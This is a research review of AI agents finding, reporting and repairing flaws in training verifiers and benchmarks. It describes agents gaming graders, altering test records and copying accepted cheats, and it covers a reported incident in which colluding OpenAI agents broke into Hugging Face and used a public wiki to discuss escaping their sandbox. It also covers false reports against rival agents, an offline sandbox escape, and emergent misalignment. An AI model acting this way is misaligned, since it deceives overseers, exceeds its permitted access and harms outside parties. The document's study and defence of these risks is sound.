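The objection about hoarding, which means keeping a flaw secret to profit from it later, comes mainly from human bounties. Wang, Banchio and colleagues note that brokers who buy exploits often offer far more than official programmes, though for a much narrower range of flaws. For a model in training, the alternative to reporting is to use the exploit and collect full marks. If a rejected report earned nothing, a 10% bonus would make reporting the better choice only when judges accepted more than 91% of accurate reports (1 / 1.1). The 110% proposal allows a second attempt, which would lower this threshold.

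The proposals do discuss the related risk that a model might use an exploit and then conceal it. One suggestion is to ask the model about exploits after the task, without penalising the earlier work if it confesses, because a penalty could teach it to hide what it did. The developer could instead leave that work out of training, or let the model keep the reward from the flawed verifier. Keeping the reward means the model loses nothing by confessing, but it also reinforces the exploit.

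Rewards for reporting flaws could encourage people to create flaws to report, though this is an inference from the incentives and the proposals don't develop it as an objection. Creating a flaw requires some control over the task. Palisade's contributors had that control because they built the environments they submitted, and one winning entry had a checker designed with a flaw. The rules allowed this because Palisade was paying for the agent's behaviour, not for finding the flaw. If a bounty for flawed verifiers gave people the same control, they could plant flaws and collect the reward for reporting them.

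An agent could do something similar if it can edit its tests. Rerunning the reported exploit on an untouched copy of the task should expose this. This check would not help if the agent had also written the original task or an earlier repair. One of the proposals addresses a related risk. Models could submit repairs along with their reports, but a repair might introduce unexpected behaviour, so the proposal suggests having a trusted model write the code from the reporting model's brief advice.

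The proposals also discuss the risk that a model will neglect its real task. If a report earns more reward than a pass, searching for flaws may become more attractive than doing the work. If a model that finds a flaw can predict that the developer will discard its work on the task, it also has no reason to finish. Google's results may show a milder version of this in people. After the rewards changed, the share of flaws from the second-lowest tier fell by about half, possibly because researchers moved their effort to better-paid targets.

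Supporters reply that failed searches earn no reward, so models should return to the task once the easy flaws are gone. Rewarding the report separately from the task would also reduce the conflict, but it would not solve the problem of discarded work. The labelled trial run avoids most of that problem because its purpose is to find exploits, and the developer does not need the model to learn the task until later. However, it requires an additional training run and reveals only the exploits that the trial model finds and labels.

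## Do agents collude against the scorer?

Agents collude when they cooperate against the purpose of the people who run or score them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents colluded for several days while trying to fool a benchmark's scorer, and hundreds of them broke into another company's systems in the process. There is no comparable evidence of collusion among agents assigned to find and repair exploits. But experiments show that agents copy one another's shortcuts and that some file false reports against competitors.

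### How isolated agents found one another

The agents were working on ExploitGym, where they must use an assigned vulnerability to retrieve each flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it switched off some of their usual safeguards. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

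Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the incident. METR published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

The agents all downloaded software from the same internal service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to leave a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

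According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already left messages for one another in the same service during training in May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found agents in an ExploitGym run using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy agent traffic then crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

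### Days of work to pass a check that did not exist

METR found that within about four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe, mistakenly, that the scorer would read the record of each run to check how they had got the flag. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the scorer would see this in the record.

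The agents started several large projects to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version, while others tried to alter the records of their runs or interfere with the grading. One agent became a leading coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, pausing others' work and proving who had sent a message.

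This coordination often broke down. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. Others overwrote shared files or acted on confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. They had falsified parts of their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contain such changes, but all the cases the investigators noticed were small tests.

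### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could help the group only if an agent was willing to fail its own task. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer tried an action that might crash its environment. Its transcript ends right after the attempt, and the other agents warned one another not to repeat the action.

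Another agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it. A recruiter argued that the agent was poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result might save hundreds of others. The agent decided to honour its commitment, but METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

The agents may have seen these sacrifices as smaller than they look. Several volunteers believed they had already failed, and one reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version because the risk to its task seemed too high for the likely benefit.

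Still, self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice agents using others' work without contributing. The investigators judged that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the results alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents thought datasets on Hugging Face might include records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others left their projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part, and the total reached about 700.

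According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

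Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, without identifying whose they were. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

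### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the message boards in May and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

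OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the text, but it stands by its findings.

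*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two critics of these terms. Peter Wildeford, who researches AI policy, argued that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate.

The amount of material was also a problem, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, so their findings about the agents' motives depend much more on Sol's interpretation than their counts of agents and messages do. The counts are fairly solid, since the investigators estimate that their data cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

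### Cheating, curiosity or something graver?

OpenAI describes the incident as reward hacking by models that looked for solutions online instead of doing their tasks. It blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents to join in. METR's investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

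The investigators had Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
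| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol labeled the main motive as the scorer for about 60% of agents, and as solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Nobody inspected these labels in detail, but they suggest that both accounts are partly right.

Curiosity seems to have played a smaller part. The agents wanted to know about the scorer because they wanted to pass, but many had no clear idea how the attack would help them pass. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find hidden records of earlier attempts at its own task, although another agent had already searched one dataset and found none. It also reasoned that it had a large budget and could help the wider group.

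The agents' conduct was serious, even if their motive may have been narrow. They often recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Another agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and one vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data, which the agent that had suggested it accepted. But no agent alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so.

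OpenAI's report calls this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. Krueger told Nolan that people keep putting off the question of how to prevent another incident, and that the AI in the next one will be smarter.

There is less evidence that the agents had formed a lasting aim of their own or were conspiring against people. They mostly tried to deceive the automated scorer and security checks, and the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans. That finding is not conclusive, because it came from searches run by Sol. The cooperation may also simply have come from training. OpenAI gives its models a tool for working with other agents, and it found that training had reinforced improvised communication even when that tool was switched off.

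The evidence best supports the view that the agents were trying to pass a test and were willing to attack outsiders to do it. This is still collusion, and it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

### The German wiki

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had also used DSEWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming that anyone can edit, as a message board. According to a timeline published by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting links there on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the first posts on 2 June, but two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages, they created backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

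Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki by agents, which shared tips for cheating on tests OpenAI was running. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 names, posted test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. The researchers reconstructed events from the posts and acknowledge that they don't know everything the agents did.

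Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters published it in September, and that the company described the activity as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI disputed that the activity was hacking. The posts stopped abruptly after visitors apparently linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki, so the researchers inferred that the company had shut the agents down in June.

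Other sites may have served the same purpose. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts and often lack independent confirmation. The volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company.

Shared answers are a particular problem because evaluators usually treat each run as a separate test. Passes by 100 agents normally look like strong evidence that the model can do a task. But if 99 of them copied the first agent's answer, the results show only that one agent could do the task or got the answer some other way.

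### Copying a colleague's accepted shortcut

Agents can also spread an exploit without agreeing to cooperate. Vaid found that 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, but mainly studied how agents behave after seeing some. Each programming problem had one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

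Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which marked any code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These two figures come from live teams, so they may exaggerate the effect. If some problems led to more cheating than others, agents working on them would have been more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat themselves. Vaid therefore ran a controlled experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% when they could see no accepted cheats to 96% when they could see one. Seeing one accepted cheat also raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's went up from 17% to 58%. The effect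 for Luna is smaller than in the live teams, but it is large for all three models.

Agents seem to copy an accepted cheat both because its acceptance implies permission and because it shows them how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which removed the permission but left the method visible. Copying fell from 96% to 68%.

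For the same reason, catching a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record (34%) went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped more, especially before the system had accepted the cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

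Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But the rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem spread from neighbour to neighbour, yet all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

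Models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Not all of Anthropic's models were this resistant. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied reward hacks from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that cheating can also spread through code written for other tasks. Fourteen models received submissions from agents trained to hack and used them as references for their own work. Some leading commercial models adopted the hacks, while most models with downloadable weights rarely did. The paper notes that copying a hack requires both the skill and the willingness to use it, so a low rate may just mean that a model lacked the skill.

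Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The results therefore show how easily an accepted exploit can spread, but not how often this happens in real teams. They also suggest that keeping audit records where agents doing ordinary tasks can read them is risky, since a record of successful exploits resembles what Vaid's agents copied.

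### False reports against competitors

Agents that compete, unlike those in Gomez's experiment, may have a reason to file false reports. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes simulations of three competitive settings, in which agents marketed on social media, ran rival chatbot services, or managed fishing companies sharing a lake. Agents had to follow rules, such as not making deceptive claims, and could report others for breaking them. In the simplest version, any report immediately removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing more.

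Half the agents in each simulation were deliberately bad. Some came from a model fine-tuned on harmful advice and insecure code, which were unrelated to the simulations or to reporting. In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed many false reports, and honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think the agents were being strategic. Removing any rival helped them win customers in the marketing and chatbot settings, but in the fishing setting they shared the lake with the other companies and had an interest in removing those that took too many fish.

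Having a small model check each report improved the results in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing agents that made false reports worked very well in some combinations but did worse than removing agents at random in one, because it punished honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse.

The most consistent method gives each agent a reputation, which determines how much its reports count:

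reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty for false reports)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Suppose it then files three valid reports and three false ones. If each false report adds 1 to the penalty, its reputation falls to 5/9, or about 0.56, so it can keep mixing true and false reports without losing much influence. If the first false report adds 3, the second 6 and the third 9, its reputation falls to 5/24, or about 0.21. This escalating penalty ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It never removes an agent for a false report, so an agent that makes an honest mistake only loses some influence.

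Ye and Steinhardt did not study searches for exploits, and they deliberately made half their agents bad, so the results don't predict how often ordinary agents would lie about a rival. But training can create the same kind of competition, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If two of four attempts pass, each pass receives a credit of +0.5 in the simplified calculation used earlier. If one passing attempt got the other disqualified with a false report, the average would fall to 0.25 and the accuser's credit would rise to +0.75. A developer who let attempts report one another would therefore reward successful false accusations.

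### When finder, fixer and judge share a model family

Researchers often use closely related models to find exploits, repair verifiers and judge the results. Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. In Rajan's audit of training data, Claude models wrote the probes and reviewed the results.

Related models might miss the same flaws because they learned from similar data. This would make an audit less reliable, but it would not be collusion. Collusion would require one model to favour another, such as a fixer leaving a gap for the finder to use again, or a judge approving a hack because it sympathised with the agent responsible. No published experiment seems to test for this in a search for exploits, so for now it is conjecture. An agent that hides what it found can also be hard to tell from one that found nothing.

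The closest documented case comes from the investigation of the July incident, where GPT-5.6 Sol analysed transcripts mostly from another OpenAI model. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocuous description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

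The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they could not rule it out, particularly because copies of Sol had taken part in the incident. Sol also made many ordinary mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data. Its leniency could be another sign of poor judgement, and there is no way to tell whether the shared model family contributed to it without a comparison model from another company.

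In July, different models also cooperated with each other, as copies of Sol joined a group made up mostly of copies of the research model. Using different models as finder and fixer would therefore not rule out collusion, though these two models came from the same company and may have learned similar habits.

Zeng and colleagues' results are slight evidence against the idea that a fixer leaves gaps for other models in its family. GPT-5.6 Luna did the repairs in their hacker-fixer loop. If it had left gaps that its own family could easily find, GPT-5.6 Sol should have done unusually well in blind attacks on the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, but Sol succeeded slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The experiment was not designed to detect collusion, and it would have missed a gap known only to Luna. The agents in the loop also had no obvious reason to help one another,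 although some of the agents in July helped their peers when they had little to gain from it.

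## What else can go wrong when agents are given this role?

Training a model on exploits can make it behave worse in work unrelated to verifiers. A search for exploits can also reach systems outside the test, and exploits that researchers publish may help other agents cheat. Developers have safeguards against each of these risks, but most measured results come from small experiments.

### Prompting an auditor or training one

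Wang and colleagues gave Claude Code instructions and tools to audit benchmarks but did not change its weights. Reinforcement learning that rewards exploits, whether deliberately or because nobody noticed a flaw, does change the weights, and people may later use the resulting model for other work.

The evidence that exploits change a model's behaviour elsewhere comes from models trained on them, so it is a poor argument against prompting a model whose weights stay fixed to audit a verifier. It does apply to the proposed trial run in which a model earns rewards for exploits it labels, and it would apply if a developer trained a model on audit transcripts.

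Asking a model to find exploits during training seems to make it learn reward hacking faster. EleutherAI's researchers tried to teach reward hacking to Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters through reinforcement learning. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

The main evidence that reward hacking spreads to other behaviour is Anthropic's November 2025 study, which found the increase in deception and sabotage mentioned earlier. The models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning in a realistic production setting. Anthropic then tested them on chat-style questions, agentic scenarios and realistic Claude Code sessions. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly.

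Ordinary safety training only partly fixed the problem. Anthropic trained the models further with human feedback on chat-style prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this removed the misalignment from chat-style tests but left up to 70% of it in some agentic ones. A developer who had run only the chat-style tests would have thought the model was fixed.

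Other researchers have found the same effect outside Anthropic's training. Dubiński and colleagues cite *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) as another case in which training on reward hacks led to broader misalignment.

When a few hackable tasks are mixed with many sound ones, the usual tests may miss the resulting harm. Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar idea by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, which resembled the insecure examples. The experiment was small, and insecure code is not the same as reward hacking.

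After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found a narrower effect in its own training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment during one training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. According to Axios, training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

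OpenAI also kept training after it had found part of the problem. Rogero says that in early July it revoked the administrator access that agents had gained to an internal system and fixed the flaws they had used. The fixes closed particular routes, but the models kept looking for others and soon had a new message board.

### Learning to please the grader

Besides specific exploits, a model can learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

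The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict between what a grader rewards and what OpenAI's leaders want. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and received a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

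They did this with an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training on the documents showed that the late version would keep the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The training did not make it less honest, since it had broken the promise about as often before. The early version's behavior depended much less on what it believed the grader rewarded.

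The trend also appeared in choices that don't matter morally, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leaders. When the documents described a conflict between the preferences of users and leaders and didn't mention the grader, the models' behaviour changed much less during training.

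Højmark and colleagues' most relevant result for exploits comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where both learned to cheat by altering the tests. They measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards whatever it believed the grader preferred. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average shift on one style choice was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models had apparently learned more than how to alter tests.

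This is good evidence that training on exploits can make a model more sensitive to its grader, although the size of the effect varies widely between models. The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could repeat the measurement during training, because a sudden rise might be an early sign that a grader is rewarding the wrong thing, but they haven't tested this.

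The finding complicates proposals to reward a model for reporting flaws. The model might learn to report a flaw only when it expects a judge to reward the report, and it would look honest as long as the judge was watching. Examining the model's internals may eventually help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished more hackable environments from less hackable ones, and that the distinction grew during training.

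### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

If a model is going to exploit a flaw in training anyway, developers can at least change what the exploit means to the model by telling it that reward hacking is acceptable. Anthropic has used this technique, which is called inoculation prompting. The developer adds a line to the training prompt and removes it before using the model. According to Anthropic, models learn to associate cheating with bad intentions from the text used in their initial training, and the added line interrupts this association.

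Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's study. Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. It makes hacking less likely to lead to broader misalignment, but does not stop the model from hacking during training.

The permission also has to be in the prompt when the model makes its attempts. Anthropic tried adding it to the prompts of finished attempts and fine-tuning a model on the edited transcripts, but that model was still misaligned, especially in agentic tests.

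The main weakness of the method is that the misbehaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that told it to. When they asked the model unrelated questions with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

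Even a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can set off the behaviour. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters in role play. When tested without that prompt, the model almost never said it was Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation said so 31% of the time. When tested with the prompt, it nearly always said so. Telling it never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases, though the rates varied widely between training runs.

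Including the model's reasoning in the training data seems to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the original prompt 6.3% of the time when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training examples and 3.1% when they kept it. Anthropic's models also reasoned throughout their training and learned from their own attempts, which may be why inoculation worked better for them. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their rates can't be applied directly to it.

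Later work supports the idea that the bad behaviour is still there and can return in the right context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring it back most strongly when they produce internal activity similar to that produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine the behaviour to an invented word, which should rarely come up by accident, but all three of the other prompts it tested still increased misalignment.

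Exploit-finding agents may be especially prone to this weakness, because a request to audit a verifier closely resembles an inoculation prompt. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes a prompt saying that the training run is meant to test environments for flaws, and that reward hacking is therefore helpful. If a developer trained a model with such a prompt and later asked it to audit a benchmark, the request might bring back the behavior that inoculation had suppressed. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which used an audit request as the later prompt. A developer could avoid the problem by auditing with a model that had not been trained on exploits, and by discarding any model that had been through a trial run.

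### Penalising or discarding hacks

Another option is to catch hacks during training and stop the model from learning from them. In one small experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose verifier had a deliberate flaw. Before this training, the model almost never exploited the flaw, but afterwards it did so 79% of the time. Using a perfect detector to penalise every hack kept the rate near zero. Excluding hacks from training instead of penalising them gave a rate of 0.9%.

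Real detectors make mistakes. When the researchers made their perfect detector wrong 10% of the time, the penalised models hacked in 15% of cases on average, because one training run learned the exploit anyway. A judge model was much worse, with only about 50% accuracy at spotting hacks during training. Inoculation prompting gave modest protection that varied widely between runs. All these figures come from one small model and one kind of flaw.

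Rogero notes that when developers penalise a model for what a monitor finds in its written reasoning, the model may learn to disguise the reasoning and keep hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes six toy environments, built for very small models, in which penalties failed to suppress the hacks that the monitor could not detect. Gradient routing is instead meant to confine the unwanted learning to one part of the model, which developers can then remove.

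### When the search leaves the sandbox

A fixed model can still do damage if its search reaches a real system. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* described an accidental example. The company, which makes tools for training and testing models, was preparing an experiment on monitors that can stop an agent mid-run. It put agents in a sandbox with no web access and asked them to find a code word it had removed from their files.

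The staff expected every agent to fail, but one run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, returned the right word. Even an offline sandbox needs an open connection for the agent to work, and the model had used that connection to reach the public web, which the designers had not intended.

The model did no harm. It read a public page, and Prime Intellect found no sign that it had gone further. Its instructions also required it to keep investigating until it had firm evidence, with no option to give up, so it may have thought it was allowed to use the connection. But nobody had asked it to look for exploits, and an agent told to attack its verifier would have more reason to try a connection like this.

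Prime Intellect found that the same weakness also affected several widely used programs for running models, and that an attacker could have used it to reach other systems through them. It reported the flaws, and the programs' developers fixed them or provided settings to block the route. It also warned METR and AISI before publishing, because they test unreleased models with weaker safeguards.

An exploit aimed at a score can also compromise the computer that calculates it. Wang and colleagues found that AgentBench's software container had privileges its tasks did not need, so an agent that could run code in the verifier might have taken control of the host machine. They advise designers in their checklist to remove such privileges and to limit internet access to the sites a task requires. They ran BenchJack in a container with reduced privileges.

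OpenAI had some warning before the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, an internal team saw in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their sandboxes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That judgement was made in hindsight, but it suggests that internal tests had weaker protection than ordinary customers' requests.

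Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned run while it improved its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November its frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, much as agents test a verifier in an audit.

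Anthropic made a similar decision in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites without authorisation, including some run by US government agencies. Claude usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access although it called the impact minimal.

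Cutting off internet access should prevent the most direct kind of harm, but no published before-and-after escape rates show how well it works. The Prime Intellect case is a reason to test a sandbox that is supposed to be offline before trusting it. The restriction also prevents agents from auditing how a benchmark behaves on the live web. This is probably a small drawback for code audits, which need little from outside the sandbox.

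### What published exploits teach

Researchers who find exploits usually want to share them. Bercovich and colleagues published Terminal Wrench, a dataset of hackable tasks and recorded hacks, to give benchmark maintainers a list of tasks to fix, researchers real examples of reward hacking, and people who build monitors material to test them on. Their paper does not discuss whether future models might learn from the examples. Wang and colleagues also released BenchJack's code and prompts, along with a version that loads into an ordinary coding agent. This makes it equally easy for benchmark designers to check their work and for others to look for ways to cheat.

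Monitoring has already benefited from this work. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agents' full reasoning, 62% when the team had rewritten the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and 44% when it saw only the agents' actions and their results. These differences matter to developers who rely on reading an agent's reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) has since used the data to study detectors, and *RH-Detect* (2026) has added it to a benchmark that already contained 72,384 entries from nine datasets, including School of Reward Hacks.

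Some current models can use a published exploit as soon as they read about it, as Claude Opus 5 did in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. An agent with web access could find descriptions of exploits itself.

It is less clear how much a future model would learn from exploits that happened to be in its training data. A 2025 Anthropic post is titled *Training on documents about reward hacking induces reward hacking*. Højmark and colleagues also changed their models' behaviour with documents alone, but those documents described what a grader rewards, not how to cheat it. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on actual exploits, and 371 examples were enough for some models to start using new kinds of exploit too. None of this is quite the same as training a model on billions of ordinary pages that include a few published exploits.

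The effect may be weaker in that case. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models could state what the documents had taught them but often failed to act on it during a task. They got a stronger effect partly by leaving ordinary text out of the fine-tuning, whereas a developer's initial training consists mostly of ordinary text. But developers may also train on exploit data deliberately. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* fine-tunes a model on Terminal Wrench in one experiment. This is useful for research, but doing the same with a model meant for general use would carry the risks of training described above.

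Repairing a flaw before publishing it lets maintainers benefit from the discovery and leaves agents less to copy. Prime Intellect did this with its sandbox escape, though it also argues that developers need to share exploits widely so that everyone can fix them quickly. Zhong and colleagues found on KernelBench that repairs can work well against published strategies. On Terminal-Bench, repairs made a large difference only after Zeng and colleagues also moved the verifier out of the agent's workspace.

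Openness can also help with repairs. Efroni expects Terminal-Bench 2.1 to contain fewer unknown exploits than its predecessor because the community's review led to so many revisions. But private copies of a benchmark, and training environments derived from it, may keep the old verifier long after the public version has changed, and a published exploit will still work on them until someone applies the fix.
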